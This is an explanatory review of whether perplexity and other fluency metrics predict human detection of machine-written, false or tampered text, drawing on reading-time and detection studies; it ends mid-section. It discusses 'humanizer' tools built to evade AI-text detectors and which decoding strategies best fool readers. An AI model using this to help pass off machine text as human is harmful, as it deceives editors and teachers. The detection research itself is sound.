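# Do automated fluency metrics predict whether human reviewers catch deceptive AI text?

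## What fluency metrics measure and what counts as catching deception

A fluency metric is an automatic score of how natural a text reads. The best known is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word. Engineers use perplexity mainly to compare language models, but researchers also use it to study deceptive text. These researchers often need to know whether people would notice that a text is machine-written, altered or false. Testing this with people requires recruits, instructions, honest texts for comparison and money. Perplexity takes seconds to compute, so researchers often report it where they should report a human result.

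In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) trained three models to rewrite AI prose so that it reads as though a person wrote it, then judged the rewrites with five kinds of automatic measure and no human readers. One measure was perplexity, which Paneru called an "indirect proxy for naturalness" and interpreted with caution. Using an easily computed proxy in place of the outcome of interest is reasonable if the proxy tracks that outcome. Checking whether it does requires defining what the score measures and what counts as a person catching deception.

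### Surprisal and perplexity

The building block is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a word in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10. Perplexity averages the surprisals and then undoes the logarithm. For a text of N words w₁ … w_N:

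surprisal of word i: sᵢ = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = 2^((s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N)

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) writes the same quantity as the Nth root of one over the probability of the whole text. Natural logarithms give the same answer if the exponential uses the same base.

If a model gives the four words of "the soup was cold" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If "cold" is changed to "Tuesday" and the model gives that word a probability of 1/1024, the average rises to 3.5 bits and the perplexity quadruples to about 11.3. This is equivalent to an even choice among about 11 words at each step, up from 2.8.

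### What moves the score besides fluency

Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, because the model supplies every probability in the formula. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives each colour an equal chance, and 1.89 under a model that gives red a probability of 0.8. They also trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored another 1.5 million words from the same paper. The perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two words.

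They add that scores from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, which they often don't. Modern language models read tokens (words or fragments of words), and each model family divides text into tokens differently. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, isolate the effect by looking at untrained models. A model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens gives each token a probability of 1/V, so its perplexity is exactly V, and the model with the smallest vocabulary looks best although none of them has learned anything. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, the usual fix, doesn't remove the problem. The result equals tokens per byte times bits per token, and as the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, but the changes don't cancel out. On English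 web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. So a perplexity of 20 in one paper and 30 in another that used a different scoring model doesn't show that the first paper's texts were more fluent.

Perplexity also depends on a text's length, even when the scoring model stays the same. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores fell as passages got longer, settling only beyond about 100 tokens. A measure of quality should have scored these passages fairly uniformly. A sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and another scored 187.9, but the two together scored 60.6. The opening words of a text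 are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a large share of the average in a short text. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) contains a more extreme case, in which putting a long string of nonsense words that any human reader would have spotted in front of a short Chinese sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

Wang and colleagues found the same perverse result with repetition. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve more times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. Deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169.3 to 279.5. Most readers would forgive or overlook a missing full stop, but not a phrase repeated twelve times. These averages need some care because the scores vary enormously (the original passages with the mean of 169.3 had a standard deviation of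 1,009), and a few extreme passages can shift the mean a lot.

Perplexity also varies with genre and formatting. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured it across 546 kinds of English text and code. One model's perplexity was 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers and 14 on an overlapping collection of academic writing. They warn that such gaps can come from how the files were processed rather than from the writing itself. Register has a smaller but still large effect. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compares seventeenth-century Italian with modernised versions that have the same meaning. The originals average 2.42 times the perplexity of the modernised versions, and the ratio is 3.22 for an academic text of 1687. A reader expecting a seventeenth-century letter would presumably be more suspicious of the modernised version, despite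 its lower perplexity.

### Other fluency scores

Some studies count the errors that a grammar checker flags, usually per sentence or per hundred words. The count is easy to interpret, but it includes only violations of the checker's rules, and most competent prose, whether honest or deceptive, has few of those.

Others ask a language model to judge fluency directly. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, examined 19 tools that paraphrase AI text, most of them "humanizers" sold to help text evade AI detectors. (The three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector.) They read samples and sorted the tools into three tiers by quality, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the more fluent of each original passage and its rewritten version. GPT-4o preferred the rewrite 26.0% of the time for the best tier, 14.67% for the middle tier and 2.67% for the worst. This matches the researchers' ranking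 of the tiers, which counts in favour of this kind of metric. But the test is coarse, with three tiers and 25 samples per tool, and the researchers were judging the quality of text they knew a machine had rewritten, not trying to catch deception.

A third family turns perplexity into a detector by comparing it with a baseline. Binoculars, one of the better known, divides a text's log-perplexity under one language model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are to a second model. An unusual topic tends to raise both quantities, so the ratio changes less than raw perplexity would. *Style as a Confound* (2026) evaluates 13 detectors and groups Binoculars with five others that rely on model probabilities or on likelihood ratios between models. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a newer variant that shuffles a text and measures how the perplexity changes.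 Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, instead use shuffling to measure whether an explanation is coherent as a story, partly because a relative change in perplexity is less affected by the length and repetition effects that Wang and colleagues found. Ratios of this sort are better measures than a raw score, but the detectors are designed to separate machine text from human text and don't take into account how a human reader would react.

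### Low perplexity: natural or machine-like?

Researchers read a low score in two opposite ways.

On the first interpretation, low perplexity means the prose is natural and therefore hard to notice. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) calls perplexity a "weak proxy" for fluency and illustrates it with invented but plausible values: 18 for "It is freezing today", 22 for "A dog is sleeping on the sofa", and 120 for a jumble of words. A metric that separates sentences from jumbles gives some indication of what readers would notice, at least when the alternative is gibberish.

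On the second reading, low perplexity is a sign that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to pick probable words. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the median perplexity of machine text is 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text, depending on the scoring model. In the same paper, detectors that use only perplexity reach an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.931. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Light editing by a machine lowers perplexity less. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 22.8, which fell to 17.7 after GPT-5.4 rewrote them but only to 21.8 after Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

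Perplexity does not always separate human text from machine text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a result by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven AI detectors on essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays that all seven detectors wrongly flagged had significantly lower perplexity. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares LLaMA, a conventional model that writes one word after another, with LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines a whole passage in steps. LLaDA's perplexity looked human when it paraphrased (44.62, against 43.03 for the human originals and 18.37 for LLaMA) but strongly machine-like when it wrote abstracts (17.26, against 25.27 for LLaMA).

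Paneru's perplexity results can be read in two ways. The human reference texts scored 23.69, rewrites from BART-large scored 27.15, and rewrites from the much larger Mistral-7B scored 9.03. If lower perplexity means more natural text, Mistral's rewrites were by far the most natural. Paneru instead treats scores far below the human figure as a sign of over-smooth, predictable text. Mistral's low score may also reflect length and repetition, which both lower perplexity. Its rewrites averaged 77.9 words, against 50.8 in the human texts, and used a much narrower range of words. Asking readers could have settled which rewrites sounded human.

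### Three things a reviewer might catch

"Reviewer" here means anyone who judges a text, from a paid annotator to a journal referee, and reviewers may look for different faults.

Authorship deception means passing off machine-written text as human-written. The standard example is a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, and every claim in it may be true. Content deception means presenting false or misleading claims or data, whoever wrote the text. For example, a researcher might write a paper in their own words reporting a clinical trial that never took place. The two often occur together, since a chatbot can write the fake paper too, but they need to be measured separately because a referee who correctly suspects that a machine wrote the paper may still believe its data.

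Tampering means making small changes to an existing text that are meant to go unnoticed. *RedAct* (2026) describes a benign case, in which AI agents' logs are rewritten so that outsiders cannot copy the skills recorded in them. Its top naturalness grade is for a log with "no visible sign of processing".

Perplexity is statistically linked to authorship, whatever the direction of the link. It has no direct link to whether the content is true. In the example above, "the soup was cold" has a perplexity of 2.8 whether the soup was cold or scalding. Tampering can raise perplexity, but averaging dilutes the increase. If the swapped word from that example, which jumped from 2 bits to 10, is put into a 400-word text that otherwise averages 1.5 bits per word, the perplexity rises only from 2.83 to 2.87, even though a reader who reaches the wrong word may stop abruptly.

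The rewriting in *RedAct* was extensive enough to raise perplexity from 2.78 to 3.78. The paper takes this modest rise as a sign that the text had not degenerated. Unlike many studies, it also had two annotators grade 50 rewritten logs for naturalness, and the average was 7.14 out of 10. But the paper reports no grades for untouched logs. Those might have averaged 9.5, which would suggest that people can see the tampering, or 7.1, which would suggest that they can't.

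### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Measuring how well reviewers catch deception requires both the hit rate, which is the share of deceptive texts they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest texts they flag. The hit rate alone is not enough because a reviewer who flags every text gets a perfect hit rate without distinguishing deceptive texts from honest ones.

Accuracy combines the two into one figure, which hides the difference between them. *MAGE* (2023), a large collection of texts by humans and 27 language models, includes a test in which advanced linguistics students and ChatGPT served as judges on the same task. Averaged over human and machine texts, both were right about 54.5% of the time, but they reached that average in completely different ways.

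| Judge in *MAGE* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics students | 48.0% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.5% | 0.70 |

The students flagged nearly half of everything. ChatGPT flagged almost nothing, but when it did raise a flag, it was right much more often. The last column, calculated here from the two rates, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

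d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the underlying model, each text arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer flags the text if that suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion that deceptive texts arouse and the average for honest texts. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer tells the two apart no better than chance.

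A reviewer who flags texts readily and one who flags them reluctantly can therefore have the same d′. Someone with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 1, and so does someone with 50% hits and 16% false alarms, who just needs stronger suspicion before flagging a text. Accuracy depends on that threshold as well as on the ability to tell the texts apart, and it also shifts with the base rate, the share of texts that are deceptive. However, d′ assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with equal spread for both kinds of text. It is also sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, so ChatGPT's 0.70 is less reliable than the students' 0.23. The models in that test are long out of date, so the table is useful for its arithmetic but not as a guide to how today's readers or chatbots perform.

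### What it means for a metric to predict

A fluency metric predicts what reviewers catch if it ranks deceptive texts, or ways of producing them, by how often reviewers catch them. It doesn't have to predict the exact percentage. If three rewriting tools produce texts with perplexities of 10, 20 and 30, and reviewers flag 60%, 45% and 30% of them, then perplexity predicts the ranking perfectly, with lower scores meaning that more texts are caught. It would predict the ranking equally well if the percentages were reversed. Researchers interpret low perplexity both as a sign that text will be caught and as a sign that it won't. They therefore have to state which direction they expect before looking at the human results, because otherwise almost any strong pattern would count as a success.

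A metric might correctly rank tools by how easily reviewers catch their output, yet fail to predict which of a given tool's essays reviewers will miss. Ranking the tools would be enough for someone choosing between them, but an editor worried about one manuscript needs a metric that works on individual texts.

Hit rates can be compared fairly only if the false-alarm rates are comparable too. If the same reviewers see all the deceptive texts mixed in with the same honest ones, there is a single false-alarm rate, so ranking by hit rate gives the same order as ranking by d′. Across studies with different reviewers and different honest texts, a higher hit rate may only mean that the reviewers were more willing to call any text deceptive, so d′ is the safer basis for comparison.

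Predicting whether reviewers will catch a deceptive text is different from predicting who wrote it. On the *MAGE* collection, a trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 on texts from familiar sources, while the linguistics students were barely above chance, so the texts contained a signal that the students mostly missed. A score can therefore be excellent at identifying machine text but useless for predicting which machine texts people will catch. When reviewers are that close to guessing, there may be hardly any stable differences in how often they catch each text for a metric to predict.

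## The case that fluent text is harder for reviewers to catch

People tend to read past an ordinary sentence and stop at a strange one. If reviewers become suspicious only after something makes them stop, a deceptive text with no odd wording should get through. Perplexity measures how odd the wording is to a language model, so reviewers should catch deceptive texts with lower perplexity less often. The argument is most plausible for tampering, because a clumsy alteration leaves an odd word in the middle of normal prose.

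Automatic metrics also have strong practical advantages. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, regard human judgement as the only credible measure of quality for most kinds of generated text, but they call it "prohibitively expensive" to optimise for directly. Their comparison of text-generation methods took 146 crowdworkers and more than 38,000 ratings. Perplexity is cheap and repeatable, since a given model assigns a given text the same score every time, which no panel of people does. You and Lowd (2025) point out in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* that researchers who study tampered text have often reported automatic scores in place of human checks.

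### Odd words slow readers down

The psychological evidence is the best part of the case. When people complete the sentence "The children went outside to…", more than 90% start with "play". Almost nobody does so for "My brother came inside to…", although the word would fit too, and on average people read "play" faster in the first sentence than in the second. *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) uses this example to introduce the question of exactly how reading time depends on probability.

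The simplest theory is that readers guess each word before they reach it. If the guess is right, they spend some baseline time on the word, and if it is wrong, they pay a fixed penalty. For a word with probability p:

average time = baseline + (1 − p) × penalty

On this theory, a word with a probability of 1 in 100 costs 99% of the penalty, and a word with a probability of 1 in a million costs practically all of it. Readers would hardly distinguish the unusual from the bizarre. The rival theory is that time rises in a straight line with surprisal:

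time = a + b × surprisal

Now the difference is large. The first word has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and the second has 19.9, so the second slows the reader three times as much. Smith and Levy tested the theories by combining a language model with two large collections of word-by-word reading times. They found a logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time, as the rival theory predicts, from near-certain words to one-in-a-million words.

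They discuss two mechanisms that would produce this result. In the first, a reader collects noisy visual evidence until it is strong enough to identify the word. Each piece of evidence raises the logarithm of the word's probability by a roughly constant step, so a word that starts out improbable needs more steps. In the second, which they propose themselves, people process words in fragments, such as "can-" and then "-dy". The fragments' processing times add up, while their probabilities multiply to give the probability of the word, so the total time varies with the logarithm of that probability.

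This result suits perplexity very well. If reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, the average time per word rises in a straight line with average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

average time per word = a + b × log₂(perplexity)

Each doubling of perplexity then adds the same number of milliseconds, b, to the average time per word, which is a more direct connection to human behaviour than most proxies have. In the earlier example, changing "the soup was cold" to "the soup was Tuesday" quadrupled the perplexity, so it should add 2b per word, or 8b in total, all of it caused by "Tuesday".

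The finding has held up in larger samples. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed more than 2.2 million data points from six datasets, using a statistical method that could detect other curves. A logarithmic effect fitted better than a linear or steeper one. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) had found a linear effect with carefully controlled sentences. But FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their study. That attempt, a 2026 eye-movement experiment by Buggy and colleagues, found a logarithmic effect instead.

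### Better language models fit readers worse

Perplexity has to be computed with a scoring model, and the best available language model is a poor choice for predicting how people read. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared each model's surprisals with reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the last, even though the larger models predicted the text better. Shain and colleagues found the same pattern: the smallest version of GPT-2 fitted clearly better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

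Oh and Schuler then examined the prediction errors and found that the larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. These models have trained on so much text that they can predict words that surprise a human reader. A large model used as a proxy might therefore assign a high probability to an obscure drug name that would make a reviewer pause.

In a more recent paper, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a simpler explanation, that reading time mostly depends on how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, surprisals based on counts of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading time, and each longer sequence did worse. When they tracked ten language models through training, the models' surprisals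 matched reading times best at about the point where their predictions most resembled these simple counts, and further training made the match worse.

Michaelov and Levy argue that distant context has little measurable effect on how people read natural text, though they accept that it has some effect. There is good reason to expect this. A reader's eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs much of that time to plan the movement, so the reader often has to move on before fully working out how the preceding words fit together. If Michaelov and Levy are right, a passage that contradicts something three paragraphs earlier may cause no delay on a first reading, so long as its words commonly go together. A reviewer could still catch the contradiction by thinking about the content, which perplexity doesn't measure.

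Reviewers also read differently from the volunteers in most of these experiments. They often look for particular information and reread passages, and *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that surprisal has a smaller effect in both cases. None of these reading studies tested whether readers who slowed down had become suspicious. People often slow down at unfamiliar names without concluding that anything is wrong.

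### Predictable text and judged quality

Rating quality is closer to what a reviewer does. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and colleagues in which people had great difficulty telling machine responses from human ones of similar quality. If low perplexity makes text better, it might also make the text harder to catch.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first half of that argument. They asked their crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under the model, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. They call the fall the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a sentence about a company that has changed its phone menu to push customers towards email:

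| Continuation | Log-probability | Approximate perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled names and fragments | −229 | 2,100 |
| A sensible complaint about the company | −86 | 18 |
| A repeat of the opening sentence | −23 | 2 |

The perplexities are calculated here, assuming natural logarithms and 30-token samples, the length used in the main experiment. On the same assumptions, the turning point in the ratings is at a perplexity of about 7.

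The likelihood trap is less of a problem for this view than it first appears, at least when a model picks each word at random in proportion to its probabilities. Less than 0.5% of the text produced this way is beyond the turning point, and in the rest, more probable text was generally better, as the view requires. But people rarely use models this way. Most decoding strategies, the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, favour the more probable words, and always taking the most probable word can easily lead to repetition. Whether lower perplexity means better or worse text therefore depends partly on how the text was generated.

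Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation of the turning point in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. The information in a text is its total surprisal, and a model's entropy is the average information in the texts it would produce if it sampled from its own probabilities. They propose that people find text natural when its information is close to that average, hard to follow when it has much more, and dull when it has much less.

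They tested the idea on stories and news summaries, using several decoding strategies, with five people rating each of more than 3,000 examples. Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts both clustered around the model's entropy. Texts within one standard deviation of it received significantly higher ratings than texts outside. The worst-rated texts mostly had too little information, meaning they were too predictable. This fits poorly with the view that fluent text escapes notice, although the choice of decoding strategies partly explains it. Several of the strategies search for highly probable text, so the sample contained plenty of dull, repetitive text. A sample with more garbled text would have had more texts that failed because they were too unpredictable.

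Most chatbots now also go through training on human preferences, in which people's choices between answers determine what the model learns to write. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that this changes the relationship again. The training typically uses a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. In the ideal case, training multiplies each text's original probability p by a factor that grows with its reward r:

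new probability ∝ p × exp(r / β)

The constant β controls how strongly the training favours high rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log of the new probability equals log p plus r/β plus a constant. In any large collection of texts from the trained model, the average log of the new probability is almost always close to a fixed value, just as a long run of coin tosses is almost always close to half heads. The averages of log p and r/β must therefore add up to nearly the same total in every large collection, so collections that are more probable under the original model have lower average rewards.

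Tan and colleagues confirmed this trade-off with publicly available models, but they measured quality with a reward model's score rather than new human ratings. The result applies to averages over collections, and they warn that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern among groups disappears or reverses among the individuals within them. An editor can't conclude much from it about a single manuscript, but it gives a researcher comparing two chatbots a reason not to assume that the one with the lower perplexity writes better.

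Professional fiction is further evidence that low perplexity is not the same as good writing. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of published stories and compared each model's next sentence with the published one. The published sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. Part of this gap arose because each model scored its own output, to which it naturally assigns high probability, but the gap remained on measures designed to correct for that. It was wider for models further trained to follow instructions. More surprising writing also tended to score higher for quality, though the gains shrank at the extremes. An experienced fiction editor might well notice an AI-written story because its prose is too predictable.

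### Direct tests with reviewers

*Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring detection. Three annotators labelled 200 texts as human, machine or undecided. People wrote half of the texts, and two versions of ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers then used GPT-2 to calculate the average perplexity of the texts under each label.

| Annotators' label | Texts | Written by a machine | Average perplexity |
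|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85 | 0 | 52.72 |
| Undecided | 94 | 79 | 34.21 |
| Machine | 21 | 21 | 21.62 |

The texts that the annotators flagged had the lowest perplexity, which is the opposite of what this view predicts. Much of the difference reflects who wrote the texts, since every "machine" or "human" label was correct. A fairer test uses only the 100 machine texts and compares the 21 that the annotators caught with the 79 that they left undecided.

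Ji and colleagues report no separate average perplexity for those 79 machine texts, but a rough estimate is possible. If the 15 human texts in the undecided group averaged the same as the other human texts, the 79 would average about 30.7. The 79 could average as low as the 21 only if those 15 human texts averaged about 100, nearly twice the average for the other human texts. So the annotators probably caught the more predictable machine texts and missed the less predictable ones.

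This is limited evidence because the annotators were co-authors of the paper and gave perplexity as one reason for their labels, for example when they judged a passage about daydreaming of a giant cheeseburger to be human. Readers who had never heard of perplexity might have used other cues. The three annotators also barely agreed when working alone, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.94 after a discussion among all the authors, so the labels in the table are closer to one group verdict than to three independent ones.

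The choice of metric also matters here. On the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses word and sentence length and gives easier texts higher scores, the texts that annotators labelled "machine" scored 48.0 and those they labelled "human" scored 69.4. A researcher who had measured fluency with that formula would have concluded that the annotators caught the less fluent texts.

You and Lowd asked seven students to pick out altered samples from a mix of altered and clean ones, and concluded that automated metrics align poorly with human judgement. Across the study's ten conditions, however, the share of altered samples that students missed tended to fall as the change in perplexity grew (correlation about −0.49, calculated here, with a 95% interval of −0.86 to 0.20). This fits the view that fluent text is harder to catch, but ten conditions are too few to settle the question.

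Fluency plausibly hides tampering better than it hides AI authorship. Reviewers checking for alterations look for words that seem out of place, and fluent text has fewer of them. But when reviewers are checking whether a chatbot wrote the text, they may treat fluency itself as evidence that it did.

### A more modest version

The weaker claim that people would notice text with very high perplexity is easier to defend. Nobody would mistake the garbled phone-menu continuation, which has a perplexity of about 2,100, for a customer's complaint. "Very high" has to mean high compared with honest texts of similar length and genre, scored by the same model.

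Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text is convincing, since the text might repeat itself or sound unmistakably like a chatbot. Researchers can still reasonably use perplexity to discard obvious failures before they pay people to read the rest.

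## The case that people and metrics detect different texts

People and metrics may both usually be right about whether a machine wrote a text, but for different reasons. If so, they will be wrong about different texts. This view predicts that the relationship between scores and human judgements will be weak, or will change direction from one kind of text to another, whereas the claim that fluent text is harder to catch predicts that people will be less likely to catch text with low perplexity.

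### How much two good judges can disagree

Take a collection in which machines wrote half of the texts. Each text has a true label (1 for machine, 0 for human), a score from the metric, and a level of suspicion among readers. Call the metric's correlation with the truth r_MT and the readers' correlation with the truth r_PT. The correlation between the metric and the readers can then be anything between these two limits:

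r_MT × r_PT ± √((1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_PT²))

If the metric correlates with the truth at 0.8 and the readers' judgments correlate with it at 0.5, the correlation between the metric and the readers' judgments can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92 (0.40 ± 0.52). So the metric could predict the readers' judgments almost perfectly, or it could have a weak negative correlation with them.

Correlations behave like the cosines of angles. A metric that correlates at 0.8 with the truth is about 37° away from it, and readers who correlate at 0.5 are 60° away. If the metric and the readers deviate in the same direction, they are 23° apart and correlate with each other at 0.92. If they deviate in opposite directions, they are 97° apart and correlate at −0.12.

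This example uses a strong metric. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, its correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97, and the readers' 0.5 corresponds to 0.79. Perplexity alone has lower AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93 in *Detecting the Machine*, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.7. At 0.7, the possible range for the correlation between the metric and the readers widens to between −0.27 and 0.97.

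In the original example, if the metric and the readers share only the ability to often tell machine text from human text, their correlation will be 0.40. A correlation of 0.4 in a study that mixes the two kinds of text might therefore tell researchers nothing about which machine texts people catch. To find that out, they have to measure the correlation on machine texts alone. Every text then has the same true label, and the correlation can be anything from −1 to 1.

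*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tests whether pairs of automatic detectors flag the same texts more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. It does this separately for human and machine texts. Researchers could run the same test on a metric and a panel of readers.

### Text that fools people but not classifiers

The best-known evidence for this view is *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), which used GPT-2 text generated with three decoding strategies. Untruncated sampling can pick any of the model's 50,000 tokens, each in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling picks from only the k most probable tokens at each step, here 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the most probable tokens that together make up a fixed share of the total probability, here 96%, so the number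 of options varies from step to step.

The human texts were web pages of the kind GPT-2 had trained on, so that genre wouldn't reveal which texts were human. For each strategy, the researchers trained a separate classifier by adapting BERT, a language model, to label text as human or machine. They trained each classifier on more than 200,000 machine excerpts and a similar number of human ones.

The researchers first hired online workers as judges, whose accuracy hovered around 50%, the score expected from random guessing. They then recruited 22 university students and walked them through ten examples as a group. Each student saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt, guessed, and guessed again as the excerpt grew to 192 tokens. The table gives accuracy at full length.

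| Decoding strategy | Students | Trained classifier | Total-likelihood detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% | 61% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% | 63% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% | 65% |

The students did worst on top-k text, which was the text the classifier did best on. The students' accuracy understates the difference in how often they caught each kind of machine text, because it averages their results on machine and human excerpts. If they did equally well on the human excerpts in each comparison, they caught about 26 percentage points fewer of the top-k excerpts than of the nucleus excerpts.

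Suppose a model gives 5% of its probability at each step to words that don't fit. Each of these words is very improbable, but untruncated sampling will still choose one about ten times in 192 tokens. Readers quickly notice an odd or contradictory phrase, and they may need only one to become suspicious. Top-k sampling removes most of these words, along with the mistakes people notice.

Truncation also removes words that a human writer would have used. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the writer's actual choice in human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles fell outside a model's most probable options. On average across five models, about 8% of tokens fell outside the top 50 and 18% fell outside the top 10. At the 8% rate, a human passage of 192 tokens contains about 15 tokens that top-k sampling with k = 50 could not have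 produced. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, content words, such as nouns and verbs, were 3.5 times as likely as function words to fall outside the top 10.

A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn that a text relies too heavily on common words, even though no reader will notice that any particular word is missing. Ippolito and colleagues found that, at the first generated word, top-k sampling put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens. In human text, at least 1,100 tokens made up the same share.

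The last column of the table gives results for the total-likelihood detector, which labels an excerpt by whether its probability under GPT-2 is closer to the average for machine text or the average for human text. When all excerpts have the same length, total likelihood contains the same information as perplexity. Like the students, this detector did worst on top-k text, though its scores differ by only a few points and so are weak evidence of agreement with them. The reversal appears in the trained classifier's scores but not in those of total likelihood, the measure in the study that most resembles a fluency metric.

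The comparison also covers only three decoding strategies. The classifier's ranking by AUROC (0.99 for top-k, 0.92 for untruncated and 0.89 for nucleus) is the exact reverse of the students', but two unrelated rankings of three items are exact opposites one time in six. The students made only 74 to 87 judgements of machine text per strategy, and Ippolito and colleagues treat nucleus and untruncated text as equally hard for people to detect. Only the comparison between top-k text and the other two is therefore solid.

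The classifiers also differed in which texts they caught. The one trained on top-k text was right 90.1% of the time on new top-k text but only 43.8% of the time on untruncated text, which is worse than guessing. So the texts an automatic detector catches depend heavily on its training, even when the same model wrote them all.

### Showing readers the word probabilities

If readers overlook a signal that a metric uses, showing it to them should help them detect machine text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built GLTR, a tool that colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and everything else purple. Human prose has scattered patches of red and purple, while the machine text of the time was mostly green and yellow.

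They tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, with up to 90 seconds for each text. Two texts in each round came from the *New York Times*, two from GPT-2, and one from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for reporting local sport and elections.

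Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. The word probabilities evidently contained information that the students hadn't been using, as this view predicts. The starting accuracy was very low, since a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. Without the colours, the students trusted 56% of the texts, although only 40% were real. They trusted Heliograf's reports more often than GPT-2's (68.6% against 51.4%).

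Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the coloured round always came second and no group did both rounds without the tool. The tutorial's general lesson that machine text is too predictable could also have helped the students.

Gehrmann and colleagues also compared automatic detectors based on word probabilities. The average word probability, the measure closest to perplexity, reached an AUROC of 0.71 ± 0.25, varying widely with the choice of sources. Counting the words in each colour band gave 0.87 ± 0.07. These counts preserve information about the few very improbable words that an average dilutes.

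Even the better method was sensitive to the choice of human texts. When Ippolito and colleagues tried a similar method with four bands, it reached only 0.52 to 0.56. They attribute the gap to GLTR's human texts, which were children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts. These differ from GPT-2's typical output in genre as well as authorship.

### Text that experts catch and metrics miss

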